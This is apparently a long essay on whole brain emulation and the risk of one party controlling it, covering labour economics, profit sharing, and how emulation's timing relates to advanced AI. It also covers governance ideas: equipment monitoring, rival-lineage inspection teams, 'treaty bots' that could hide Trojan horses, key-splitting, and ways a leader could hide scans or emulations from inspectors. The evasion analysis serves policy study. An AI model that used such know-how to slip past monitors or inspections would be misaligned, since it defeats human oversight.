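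For anyone who sees emulation as a way to survive death, the worst way to be excluded is to die before scanning is available. About 60 million people die each year, so if a leader kept scanning to itself for ten years, about 600 million would miss their chance unless somebody had preserved their brains. Hanson suggested that many of the first emulations might be of cryonics patients, whose bodies or heads were frozen after death, if permission to dissect their brains was easier to get. He advised people who wanted to be among the first to give explicit permission.

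Running an emulation could be much cheaper than making one. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an article about Hanson's book, describes retired emulations who live off investments and run very slowly to save money. If an emulation costs $10 an hour to run at human speed, and the cost falls in proportion to speed, running it a thousand times slower would cost about $88 a year, but it would experience less than nine hours in that time. The saving would be smaller if memory were expensive, because the computer must still store the emulation's whole state.

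### Who could hire emulations and who would own the gains

A sole leader could choose its customers. It would probably refuse to rent emulated engineers to a rival or a hostile state, and its price would exclude many other customers. In the illustration, clients hire 60,000 emulated lawyers under one owner and 100,000 under competition. The other 40,000 would have served people who could pay $10 an hour but not $50. Emulations would compete with workers whose jobs could be done remotely, even if those workers could not afford to hire one. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations would lack ordinary bodies.

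Ownership matters most in the long run, because human wages might eventually be worth very little. Hanson told io9 that most humans would then need assets such as shares, bonds, land or patents, and that people without them might or might not receive charity. He thought emulations' charity might mainly be offers to turn people into emulations. Caplan is more cheerful in a post on Econlib, where he reads Hanson as predicting that biological humans would have a great life and that emulations would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

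The comparison helps only people who own shares. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for the online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports Bostrom's worry that most humans might scrape by on tiny savings, unable to afford the medicines and pleasures around them. The post calls this unlikely as long as humans hold some capital, keep most of it safe from theft and fraud, and don't have too many children. Those conditions are harder to meet with a single leader. If the leader is a private company or a government, ordinary investors may be unable to buy shares in it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) points out a similar problem with AI. Most investors can't buy into startups that work in secret, and by the time a new kind of asset is visibly valuable, much of its growth may be over.

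### Why early exclusion could last

Hanson gave two conditions under which the first few people scanned would keep an advantage over everyone scanned later. One is that scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing emulation. The other is that hardware is cheap enough to run even the earliest emulations very fast. Both seem plausible for a leader with a hardware overhang.

Suppose the leader scans a chemist and runs her at ten times human speed for three years before anyone scans a second chemist of equal talent. The first now has thirty more years of experience and a known record, and the leader has already paid for her training. Employers have no reason to choose the newcomer unless she thinks differently enough to be worth the extra cost. Hanson wrote that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs. People who weren't scanned early could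 therefore remain shut out of those jobs even after scanning became cheap, although they could still buy a scan to survive.

An advantage in ownership could last even longer, because owners can spend their profits on more hardware, which earns more profit. Bostrom and colleagues add that people can pass on capital more easily than talent, and that someone who lives indefinitely need not pass it on at all. Heirs now tend to divide or squander great fortunes, but an emulated owner could keep hers for centuries.

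### Hanson and Hughes on what to do

Hanson argued in 1994 that politicians should allow emulation and copying because total wealth would rise even though wages fell, so in principle everyone could gain. A person whose savings included shares in the firms that lent money to emulations could stop working and still grow richer. Hanson hoped people would prepare by trading part of their future wages for shares in diversified funds. If voters demanded more protection, he preferred taxing emulations and copies to banning them, with the money going to those who would otherwise lose. The tax would slow growth, but less than a ban would. He noted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich.

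The bioethicist James Hughes called this future a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. He and Hanson then argued about it by email, and the Journal of Evolution and Technology published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes owned some shares but did not think they would protect him from elites who already controlled his political institutions. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, redistribution from rich to poor, and limits on copying. He also wanted labour laws for emulations, such as a rule that each must spend at least 30 percent of its computing time on itself. If the economy began to double every couple of weeks, he wanted governments to slow it down.

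Hanson protested that he had been forecasting, and that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest to analyse. He also asked whom Hughes meant by the poor. A lineage with a million members who each earn $1,000 a year would earn $1 billion, though each member would be poorer than almost any human in a rich country. Hughes answered that money should go from rich to poor however many copies there were, but admitted he found the status of lineages troubling and had no settled view.

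Hanson and Hughes disagreed more deeply about emulations that do not yet exist. If wages were far above the cost of hardware, most potential copies would never be made. Hanson counts that as a loss, because he thinks it is good to create lives worth living. Hughes thinks only existing people have rights, so he has no such objection to strict limits on copying.

Hanson's practical objection to wage rules was that people would cheat. He imagined a businessman who needs 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year for each emulation, and the legal wage is $100 a year. Hiring the workers legally costs $1 million a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself costs $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies will complain. To stop him, governments would have to inspect every computer that could run emulations efficiently, in every country. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise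 wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes thought surveillance would get cheaper and agreed that such rules would require global governance.

Hanson's reassurance depends on many people owning part of the new wealth, which is much less likely when a single leader owns the emulations. Hughes therefore has the stronger case for redistribution here. Cheating is also less of a problem while only one party has the software, because inspectors know whose computers to look at first. But the inspectors would need authority over the leader, and if the leader is a powerful government, there may be nobody with that authority.

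The monopoly profit would also be easier to tax than millions of low-paid copies. In the lawyer example, a 50 percent tax on the owner's profit would raise $800,000 an hour, enough to fully repay the 20,000 human lawyers who each lost $40 an hour. The owner would still charge $50, since the price that maximises its profit also maximises the half it keeps. If the government instead taxed each copy $10 an hour, the owner would raise its price to $55 and cut the number of copies to 35,000, and the tax would raise only $350,000 an hour.

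### Sharing the profits with everyone

Taxes in the leader's own country would do little for people elsewhere. Bostrom and colleagues, writing about superintelligent AI, argue that everyone exposed to a new technology's risks should receive some of its benefits. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk. The argument applies to emulation if a leader's project could lead to war or permanent tyranny.

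Such generosity could be cheap if growth were fast. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 percent of world output would provide every human with a basic income of $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50 to 75 times larger. That takes about six doublings, or nine years if the economy doubles every 18 months. They think whether a very rich state gives anything at all matters more than whether it gives 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

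They also suggest that the best time to agree on sharing is before anyone knows who will win. A government that thinks a rival might get there first has reason to accept a bargain in which the winner shares, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance. It no longer has that reason once it has won. Hughes similarly said he would welcome giving everyone, in rich and poor countries, shares in mutual funds. Those funds would cover the case of a single leader only if they held shares in that leader.

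An income guarantee that included emulations would quickly become unaffordable if people could copy themselves freely. At $40,000 a year each, 1,000 copies of one person could claim $40 million a year, and others would copy themselves to keep up. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough money to support it. At a return of 5 percent, an income of $40,000 requires $800,000. Members of the reading group proposed one basic income for each lineage, meaning a person and all their copies, who would have to divide it among themselves. Others replied that a copy who changed enough might deserve to leave with a share of her own, but nobody could say how much change that would take.

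## Would it be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, later or after advanced AI?

The date of the first emulation would affect how much power it gave the leader. A leader that succeeded while computers were still slow might be able to run only a handful of copies for years. One that succeeded after AI could do most human jobs might find few customers for its copies' work.

### Slow computers as a safeguard

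Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make the change more gradual. If each emulation needs an expensive computer to itself, the number of emulations can grow only as fast as people build computers or make them cheaper. Governments and rivals would see a few expensive emulations long before anyone could run large numbers of them.

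Demand for AI chips is quickly weakening this safeguard. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one mind running at human speed would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, mainly for their memory. It estimates that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 and uses a forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027. A leader with 5 percent of the stock could therefore run 45 emulations on the earlier date and 250 on the later one. These figures are rough, since an AI model helped with the post and wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed calculations. But the memory estimate, 1,600 terabytes per mind, is close to the figure obtained by scaling up from a mouse brain.

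Bostrom also thinks fast hardware progress is probably bad. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Grace's summary of his chapter, he worries that plentiful computing power lets people build machine intelligence by brute force, without understanding it, and helps small projects, which he expects to be less careful. He does see one advantage in a hardware overhang, since a sudden transition is more likely to produce a singleton. Someone who fears a single controller would count that as another reason to want emulation early.

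Eckersley and Sandberg make the weaker claim that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. The benefit presumably comes from variety. If laboratories have already scanned a thousand people when the software first works, the first emulations can have a thousand different sets of loyalties. That helps only if several institutions hold the scans, because a leader that owned them all could still choose to run copies of one person.

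This advice conflicts with the advice to hurry. If scanning advances faster than understanding, the working model comes last, and chips accumulate until it arrives.

Eckersley and Sandberg also tentatively favour open research and free software, assuming people can secure the computers that run emulations. Openness would shorten any leader's lead. But they think it may make emulation more dangerous if computers are easy to break into, since thieves who stole computing time would already have the software to run emulations on it.

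### Which technology comes last

Which of the three technologies matures last largely determines whether one party can run many copies at once and how hard it would be for others to catch up.

| Last to mature | What the leader can run at first | What a follower lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | One mind, perhaps slowly | Enough cheap chips |
| Scanning | Many copies of one person | Microscopes, and time to use them |
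| Modelling | Many copies of everyone already scanned | The working model |

If affordable computing is the last requirement for emulation to be met, everyone is waiting for the same fall in prices, so whoever owns the largest data centres has the main advantage.

The difficulty of scanning would protect a leader longest. The LessWrong post estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes and cost around $4 billion. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so a follower that started late would have to build up an industry before it could scan anyone. The leader would also have to wait to scan a second person, so if it had the capacity to run 250 emulations, it might spend a year running 250 copies of the same engineer.

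If modelling comes last, the leader's sudden gain would be hard to protect. According to the post, most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, while the rules by which neurons change are much the same in everyone. Anyone who worked out or stole those rules could apply them to any good scan.

Finding the rules may depend on money as well as insight. One method is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and then destroy them to read their molecular state. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. If it takes a hundred million, a government could pay for them and gain a lead that no university could match.

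### Emulation first, then AI

After emulation arrived, people would probably go on to build AI more capable than any emulated human, so a world that got through the first transition would face a second. Bostrom asks whether already having emulations would make the transition to advanced AI safe enough to justify going through the emulation transition as well.

He gives several reasons why emulations might help. Advanced AI would be less of a shock to a world that already had large numbers of fast digital minds. Emulations would be closer to an AI in speed and ability than biological humans are, so they would probably find it easier to control. Emulation would also extend the lead of the group that developed it, which could then build AI with little interference from others.

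That last benefit could be substantial. The LessWrong post estimates that an emulation on current hardware could run at most about five times as fast as a human. With a two-year lead, emulated safety researchers could do ten years' thinking before a rival forced the leader to hurry, although their experiments might not speed up. But if nobody could interfere with the leader's AI project, the leader could also build an AI that served only the leader. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the leader would use the time well.

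A simple calculation shows how much safer the second transition would have to be. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulation carries a 5 percent risk. If b is the risk from AI once emulations exist, the chance of surviving both transitions is

0.95 × (1 − b)

This exceeds 80 percent only if b is below about 16 percent, so emulation would have to remove at least a fifth of the risk from AI to offset its own risk. The inputs are invented. Bostrom thinks emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear once the second is included.

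His case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who doubt that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI without help, who worry less about a second transition or a world with several competing powers, or who want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. He thinks it is also stronger if emulation and AI are due at about the same time, presumably because a push for emulation could do little to change which came first if they were due far apart.

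That condition looked hard to meet in 2026. The LessWrong post quotes Schons's guess that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, though the date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The post itself predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Both are personal judgements. If they are roughly right, emulation will arrive after AGI unless somebody spends far more on it or progress in AI stalls.

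### Could emulation research produce AI instead?

Neuromorphic AI uses mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular person. Bostrom thinks work on emulation could produce it by accident, and that it is probably the most dangerous kind of AI. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and it would lack the compassion that a complete copy of a decent person might keep.

Some critics conclude that research on emulation does more harm than good, even though they would welcome a faithful human emulation. They argue that long before researchers can copy a person, they will be able to copy parts of a brain or the way its cells learn. A company could take a working model of mouse cortex, make it a thousand times larger and train it to do useful work. The result would not need to resemble a mouse or a person, so the company could finish long before anyone emulated a human.

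Inferring how neurons behave from how they look, as Zanichelli and colleagues favour, could make this worse. Critics point out that when machine learning fills gaps in a brain model, it may find a solution that works but isn't the one the brain uses. A model trained this way might behave like a particular woman for half a minute, then drift into something less human as it learned. It would be a more capable machine, but nobody could rely on it to have her values.

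The work would be hard to keep secret because it would need many specialists for many years, and they could leave and take their knowledge with them. A company might also sell partial results. If a half-finished brain model improved its AI, investors would have little reason to wait another ten years for a complete emulation.

Supporters of emulation reply that some research is much safer than the rest. Wiring maps alone don't reveal how the brain learns, and maps of the regions that produce drives such as hunger and affection might help researchers give AI better motives. Supporters also argue that AI companies are advancing quickly without neuroscience, so partial emulations would add little. Critics answer that emulation is worth pursuing only if human brains can do something important that AI can't, in which case a nearly finished emulation would let AI developers copy that ability.

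The LessWrong post estimates the effect. Its AI-written appendix lists major advances in machine learning and finds that few owed much to neuroscience, especially in recent years. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress and that a $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 percent of a year's AI progress, or a little less than a day, so on these figures the harm is negligible.

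But this estimate assumes that future neuroscience will be about as useful to AI as past neuroscience, which never produced a working model of a mammal's brain, while the critics are worried about research that succeeds. The appendix allows for success by including a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years. This speeds up AI by 10 percent on average, about three times as much as the estimate from past results.

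Some investors are betting on such a discovery. In June 2026 the startup Flourish reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). The company employs neuroscientists and AI researchers to search for the brain's basic algorithm of thought, and hopes to build AI that uses less energy and keeps learning (*Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*). By comparison, the prizes for the best projects at a 2023 workshop on emulation totalled $6,000. Because Flourish is already looking for the brain's algorithms, a small emulation project would add less danger than it would have alone. But a project that came close to success could still give AI developers what they needed.

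To add this danger to the earlier calculation, suppose a push for emulation leads either to emulation, with a 10 percent risk from the later AI, or to neuromorphic AI, with a 30 percent risk. The chance of survival is 85.5 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second, compared with 80 percent for going straight to ordinary AI. The push therefore lowers the chance of survival if it is more than about 35 percent likely to produce neuromorphic AI. This makes scanning and brain preservation the safest parts of the field to support, and work on how neurons learn the riskiest.

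### The hope of getting there before AI

Despite these risks, some researchers want to speed emulation up. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a meeting of about thirty specialists near Oxford. They met because many people had come to expect AGI sooner, and the organisers wanted to know whether emulation could arrive in time to help. The organisers reasoned that software copied from human brains would share human aims, so its presence might make unaligned AI less dangerous.

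The organisers listed three conditions for the strategy to work: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and that effort must not create new dangers. The critics dispute the third condition with their argument about partial emulations.

Progress since 2023 casts doubt on the second. At the workshop Robert McIntyre, who runs the brain preservation company Nectome, suggested that someone could upload a human brain within five years and scan all its synapses for less than $100 million. Three years later the best map of human brain tissue still covered a cubic millimetre, and the LessWrong post put the cost of a full scan about forty times higher. Schons also writes that the speed of AI development has made him less confident in one of his earlier assumptions about emulation. He now emphasises other benefits, such as testing psychiatric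 treatments on a model before trying them on patients.

### If AI comes first

Advanced AI could make emulation arrive much sooner. It could trace neurons through scans and plan experiments, but it could not make living cells grow much faster. The LessWrong post estimates that, after AGI arrives, learning how neurons change would take three to twelve months, testing the method on mice would take two to four months, and scanning a human would take another two to four. The post suggests that the whole process could take six months if almost everything went right, but would more likely take over a year.

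In that case a party that already led in AI would probably be the first to control emulation, because it would have the best automated researchers and could pay for the microscopes. Emulation would add to its lead, and a startup or small country that had specialised in emulation would have little chance of overtaking it.

By 2026 AI systems were already doing some research under human direction. The LessWrong post is a small example. Its author supplied the ideas and edited the text, while an AI model worked out many of the cost estimates.

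An emulation of an excellent scientist could supply good ideas and judgement from the start. A lead in emulation would therefore be most valuable if AI stopped improving before it acquired good judgement, because the leader could then combine its emulated scientists with the AI labour available to everyone. If AI keeps improving, the leader loses the advantage Shulman described in 2008 of being the only party able to rent computers and fill them with researchers.

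### Would anyone pay for an emulated worker?

At 2026 prices, an emulation could not compete with AI or even with living people. The 20,000 chips needed to run one mind would rent for about $40,000 an hour, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, each human-equivalent hour of work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional.

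Computing costs would have to fall 4,000-fold for an emulation to run at $10 an hour, the figure in the earlier examples. On the roadmap's price trends that would take 13 to 23 years, so emulations that arrived in the 2040s might be cheap to run. But AI would get cheaper too. The hardware for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and that ratio doesn't change when chip prices fall. It would change if programmers found a much more compact way to run a brain, or if AI models grew much larger.

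If AI could do an engineer's work for $1 an hour, no customer would pay $100 an hour for an emulated engineer. The leader would have to match AI's price, and would lose money if its hardware cost $10 an hour. The rapid growth in Hanson's model might still happen, but anyone with good AI could share in it. A lead in emulation would remain valuable only if emulations offered something that cheap AI could not.

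Their motives might be one such thing, since people have long experience of judging each other. A leader choosing someone to scan can look at forty years of that person's behaviour, and no AI model has a record like that. But the record is useful only if the copy is faithful, and small errors in emulating how synapses change could alter the person's personality. According to the LessWrong post, antidepressants and lack of sleep noticeably affect a living brain, and a one-unit change in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. A slightly inaccurate emulation might seem normal at first but behave abnormally within a year.

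The post also expresses doubt that people would be right to trust emulations more than AI. Researchers can inspect the workings of an AI model more easily than those of a brain, and will have spent much more effort on testing the model.

But a ruler who fears that his AI systems serve their manufacturer, or that his generals are plotting, might want twenty copies of the one person he trusts to watch both. At $40,000 an hour each, they would cost about $7 billion a year, which a large state could afford. Cheap AI would therefore remove most of the commercial value of a lead in emulation, but the lead could still help a ruler keep power.

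Legal standing would probably help less. Laws reserve some acts for people, such as voting and serving on a jury. An emulation could perform them only if the law recognised her as a person, and no court has had to decide whether she is one. Where a rule requires a human to approve an AI's decision, a living human could do it far more cheaply. The LessWrong post similarly sees little political benefit in adding expensive emulations to bodies that oversee AI.

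Survival is the one product of emulation that AI can't undercut, because a dying man who wants to go on living has no use for a better and cheaper mind that isn't his. But at $40,000 an hour, running his emulation at human speed for a year would cost $350 million. Running it more slowly would save little, because the number of chips it needs depends on memory.

Emulation might also be useful if governments agreed to halt AI development. Emulated researchers could then work on AI safety while the halt lasted. The LessWrong author asks how much an early investment in emulation would help in that case. Let h be the chance each month that the agreement collapses, T the number of months needed to develop emulation, and Δ the number of months the investment saves. The chance that the saving makes the difference between having emulations before the collapse and having none is approximately

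hΔ × e^(−hT)

This chance is largest when h is 1/T. If emulation takes 12 months and an investment of $100 million saves 0.3 months, the chance is at most 0.9 percent. The author also gives only a 1 percent chance to a world in which governments agree to such a halt and emulations prove useful. A supporter could reasonably choose a higher number, but the investment would have to save far more time to change the conclusion.

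### Should the leader wait?

A party that gets the first human emulation to work, with nobody else close, could start copying at once or test first. Errors in learning and temperament might take months to appear, and testing would reveal them before they were copied thousands of times. On the LessWrong estimates, running one emulation for a month would cost about $29 million. Because she would run at five times human speed, the party could observe a year of her life in about ten weeks.

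Waiting before the scan is also valuable, because scanning destroys the brain. If technicians discover afterwards that they failed to label an important protein, they can no longer label it. A leader that skipped the tests on mice to save perhaps two to four months might lose the person it most wanted to copy.

But testing uses up the lead. If output doubles every 18 months, a leader with a one-year lead would eventually be about 1.6 times its follower's size. If it spends six months on tests and the follower doesn't, the ratio falls to 1.3. With monthly doubling, the ratio would fall from 4,096 to 64. So delay reduces the leader's advantage relatively little when growth is slow, and may still leave it far ahead when growth is fast. Testing is most dangerous for the leader when its lead is only a month or two, because any serious test could let the follower overtake. The leader could lose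 less ground by testing some copies while a few others worked on tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

Delay would also mean more deaths if emulation could save lives. Bostrom observes that anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has reason to want the technology quickly. Grace replies that the same people should become more cautious once long life is within reach, because they would have more to lose in a catastrophe.

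Suppose emulation would let everyone now alive survive, unless something went wrong and killed them all. The 60 million people who die each year are about 0.7 percent of the world's population, so a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A year of testing could easily achieve that early on, when nobody has observed an emulation for long, but it might not after ten years of tests that found no problems.

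In practice, a short delay would probably lead to fewer deaths, since scanning would be too scarce at first to save more than a few people. But if the delay also pushed back everything that followed, including the year when ordinary patients could be scanned, it could eventually lead to millions of deaths. Preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime would reduce the loss, if the preserved tissue keeps what an emulation needs. A leader that chose to wait could pay for preservation, which would also give the dying and their families less reason to demand that it hurry.

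## What rules could restrain a single controller?

A cautious leader might voluntarily test its emulations, limit their number and share the profits, but rules matter if the leader is unwilling to do so. The rules proposed for emulation are untested, so the case for each rests on argument and on experience with other technologies.

### Publishing everything

The simplest proposal is to publish everything needed to make an emulation, so that no party has it to itself. The charities and governments that fund laboratories could enforce this rule on them by refusing to pay for secret work. Much of the field already publishes openly. Zanichelli and colleagues put all 24 of their datasets online, and Carboncopies expects the early stages of emulation to be open source.

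Eckersley and Sandberg argue that whether this policy is safe depends on computer security. If owners can keep intruders out of their computers, a published method presumably lets many companies and governments start at about the same time. Each can run only as many emulations as it can buy or rent hardware for. Outsiders can look for faults and hidden controls in the software, and a person who distrusts one operator can ask another to run her emulation.

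If computers are easy to break into, the same publication gives thieves everything they need except hardware, which they can steal. Suppose an emulated hacker needs a week to capture enough machines to run one more copy of herself. If every copy does the same, there will be more than a thousand after ten weeks. Secrecy would at least limit the number of people who could try this.

Research has not settled which case is more realistic. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do, then considered how better AI would change each one. He found no overall answer, because AI would help attackers in some ways and defenders in others. Scholars tend to think attackers already have the advantage, but there is no consensus.

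Defenders can design and monitor their own networks, which should make stolen processing time fairly easy to spot, since one emulation would fill hundreds or thousands of chips. But attackers need only one success, and a leader can't undo the theft of a copy by restoring a backup, as a company can after sabotage. Insiders can also do great damage with little technical skill, because they already have access. Processing time may therefore be easier to protect than the emulations themselves. This would favour openness, because thieves would struggle to find hardware for their copies and secrecy probably wouldn't last long anyway.

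A rule requiring laboratories to publish their work would be easy to break at the last step. A laboratory could build on everyone else's published work and keep quiet about the discovery that finally made its emulation function. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a laboratory that had failed. Its funders could cut off its grants when they found out, but by then it might be supporting itself with its emulations' earnings. Publication also would not redistribute chips, so the owner of the largest data centres would keep a big advantage.

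### Watching the equipment

Monitoring depends less on a laboratory's honesty. An emulation project is harder to hide than a software project, because scanning a brain could take hundreds or thousands of microscopes. Governments could require manufacturers to report large microscope orders, then send inspectors to the buyers. The field is also small enough for colleagues to notice if fifty specialists stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

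Carboncopies claims that anyone intent on using emulation for destruction "would light up like a beacon on the map" because of the electricity and hardware involved. It makes an exception for the few largest data centres, which it says are constantly monitored. But the parties most likely to lead have data centres of this kind, and the people who monitor a data centre usually work for its owner. Emulating one mind at level 4 would take about 28,000 chips of the 2026 type, which would draw 56 megawatts, or 6 percent of the power of Colossus 2. An inspector could not distinguish that emulation from an ordinary AI service by the electricity bill alone.

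Scanning can also be detected only while it is happening. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that one brain scan is enough for many emulations of the same person. A leader could close its scanning plant after the first success and keep the result on a few hundred hard drives in a locked room. More efficient computers would also make active emulations harder to find. An emulation of the size Hanson assumed would draw about 870 kilowatts on 2026 chips, but less than an electric heater on chips a thousand times more efficient.

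Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to govern what happens on any hardware able to house a digital mind, including private computers. This is partly to protect the minds, since someone could create, imprison or kill a person inside a machine without anyone outside knowing. They suggest an equivalent of child protective services. A digital inspector could search the machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the search. They warn that encryption might make some things easier to hide. If the leader were a government, it would probably run the inspections itself.

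### National control

A state can license scanning, limit copying and send the police to any company on its territory that disobeys. These powers would restrain a private controller fairly well, particularly if employees could report breaches safely. They would not restrain the state itself, which Bostrom expects to take over a successful project.

A state that regulated its own emulations would also fall behind its competitors, as Shulman argued in 2010. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and a safety rule lengthens one country's doubling time by a third, from 18 months to 24. After six years its output will have doubled three times and its unregulated rival's four times, making the rival's economy twice as large. If output would otherwise double every month, the same proportional slowdown would open that gap in four months. Shulman expected countries in this position either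 to abandon their rules or to come under the influence of a less regulated country, possibly by force. A state far ahead of its rivals could best withstand the slowdown, but nobody else could make it adopt the rules.

### An international authority or a joint project

An international authority would remove this penalty by binding every country at once. It could also deal with organisations that no single government can control. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of self-sacrificing copies spread across several countries might survive action by any one government. The authority could license scanning plants, inspect large computing centres, and ask its members to stop trading with a country that refused to admit inspectors.

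Such sanctions work better on weak countries than on a leader. The Baruch Plan failed when neither superpower would make itself vulnerable first, and a leader with working emulations would have even less reason to do so. Bostrom and Shulman think that institutions able to regulate dangerous innovations may have to exist early in the transition to advanced AI, or even before it. For emulation, those institutions would probably have to exist before the first human scan.

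An authority strong enough to overrule the leader would itself be a singleton, and anyone who captured it would control every licensed emulation. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly changes that could remove the will to reverse them. The founders could follow this advice by making the authority's powers lapse after ten years unless its members renewed them. But if its officials were emulations running at ten times human speed, they would have a century of experience in office by then.

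States could instead build emulations together. If one supplied the microscopes, another the chips and a third the model of how neurons behave, none could easily carry on alone. Their staff would work side by side and would probably notice a breach. However, the country hosting the project could lock its partners out, much as the US Congress ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946. Each partner could protect itself by keeping a complete copy of the scans and software at home, but this would create several controllers instead of one and more places from which the files could be stolen.

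### Inspectors from rival lineages

Shulman's enforcement proposal is the most detailed. Powers that already have emulations would form a joint inspection team, each contributing copies of someone it trusts. If countries A and B agreed to run no more than a million emulations each, the team inspecting A's data centres would include copies of someone B trusts.

The team runs inside a tamper-proof program with open-source code. Both countries can also check the video and audio feeds the inspectors receive, in case A is showing them a recording of an empty hall.

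The team then searches and tests the site. Each inspector has a separate way to alert the outside world, which should work even if the others stay silent. B's copies would have strong reason to report a breach that A's copies might keep quiet about.

The inspectors may send only short public messages. If each report must be "compliant", "in breach" or "unable to tell", it carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, so a thousand reports would reveal about as much as 200 letters of text. Afterwards the program resets the inspectors' memories. Shulman makes one exception, allowing other countries to use what the inspectors learned to punish a country that broke the treaty.

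The team can only raise the alarm, and the countries still have to act on it. B's inspectors might falsely accuse A of a breach, and A could hardly disprove this without revealing the secrets the system protects. Copies from neutral countries would help, as would a sealed record that a court could open after an accusation. Inspectors who forget everything would also miss gradual changes. If A added a few chips between visits, the site would look normal to every team unless the public reports included figures to compare.

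Shulman hoped that countries could expand these arrangements for keeping rivals honest until they united many superorganisms in a global singleton, a single controller that the rivals would create together.

### Who would check the software?

Bostrom and Shulman call a digital mind that enforces an agreement a "treaty bot". Two rivals could build one together in a form that both understand, but this fails if one side can add a "Trojan horse", a hidden function that the other lacks the skill to find. The less skilled side could instead design the treaty bot and the more skilled side inspect it, since a novice is unlikely to fool an expert, but this fails if the less skilled side can't build one that works.

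A follower facing a single leader probably couldn't do this, since it would never have written software to run an emulation. Shulman's teams are best suited to a world where two or more powers have emulations, and there the problem of a single controller is already less severe.

Even among equals, publishing the code would not be enough, because the host would also have to prove that its computers ran the published code and that its chips executed it correctly. Small countries without experts could rely on a chain of trust, which Bostrom and Shulman describe for AI advisers. Each country would ask an authority it already trusted to check the system, and could be more confident if several independent authorities agreed.

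### Limits inside the leader

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an organisation may find it easier to trust enforcement software for its own use, because it can have confidence in everyone who developed it. A leader that accepted limits could therefore build them in more easily than rivals could impose them. The limits would come from a constitution or a company charter, and judges, legislators or directors would enforce them.

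One limit would be to divide authority over copying. The leader could encrypt each emulation's file and split the key among the president, the legislature and the supreme court, so that any two could unlock the file together. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. In essence, the key is the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each office receives one point on the line. An office learns nothing about the key from its own point, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height, but any two offices can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. The protection weakens once a copy is running, because the emulation's unencrypted state is then in a computer's memory and whoever operates the computer might save it. The operators would therefore also have to answer to more than one office.

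Another limit would be to staff sensitive posts from several lineages, for the same reason that Feygin and colleagues favour scanning a whole team at once. If each of five independent lineages has a 5 percent chance of refusing to carry out a massacre, the chance that everyone obeys is still 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. It takes fourteen lineages to bring that chance below half.

The choice of lineages matters more than their number. If the opposition chose one of only two lineages, and officers from that lineage were 90 percent likely to refuse, the chance that both lineages obeyed would be 9.5 percent. The leader could get round this by giving an order only to the obedient lineage, so weapons would have to require officers from both. Bostrom and Shulman similarly want several groups in society to supervise any autonomous military or security force.

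Outside auditors could check how many copies the leader was running. If it declared 100 emulations that used 430 chips each, but had 60,000 chips switched on, it would have to explain the remaining 17,000. Auditors would need the right to publish their findings and protection from dismissal. A leader with something to hide would try to remove both, but doing so would at least warn outsiders.

Competition law binds companies but offers little protection against a government's own project. In the United States, a company may not monopolise a market by excluding rivals, but it may win one with a better product. The inventor of emulation would claim to have done the latter. A court that disagreed could order the company to license the method or split up. Such cases are slow. The American government sued the telephone company AT&T in November 1974, and the company did not break up until January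 1984. If a leader's output doubled every 18 months, it would grow 64-fold in nine years.

A break-up might also achieve little if copies of one person managed the resulting companies. The copies could keep prices high without communicating, and price-fixing cases usually require evidence of an agreement. Compulsory licensing would create more independent competitors, but security agencies might object to spreading the technology.

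### Rights for emulated people

Emulations would often be the people best placed to notice a breach and those with the most to lose from it, and legal rights could let them act on it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, mentions the danger of a person's mind being run on a system controlled by someone who does not have their interests at heart. It adds that this may worry people more if they believe the emulation would really be them.

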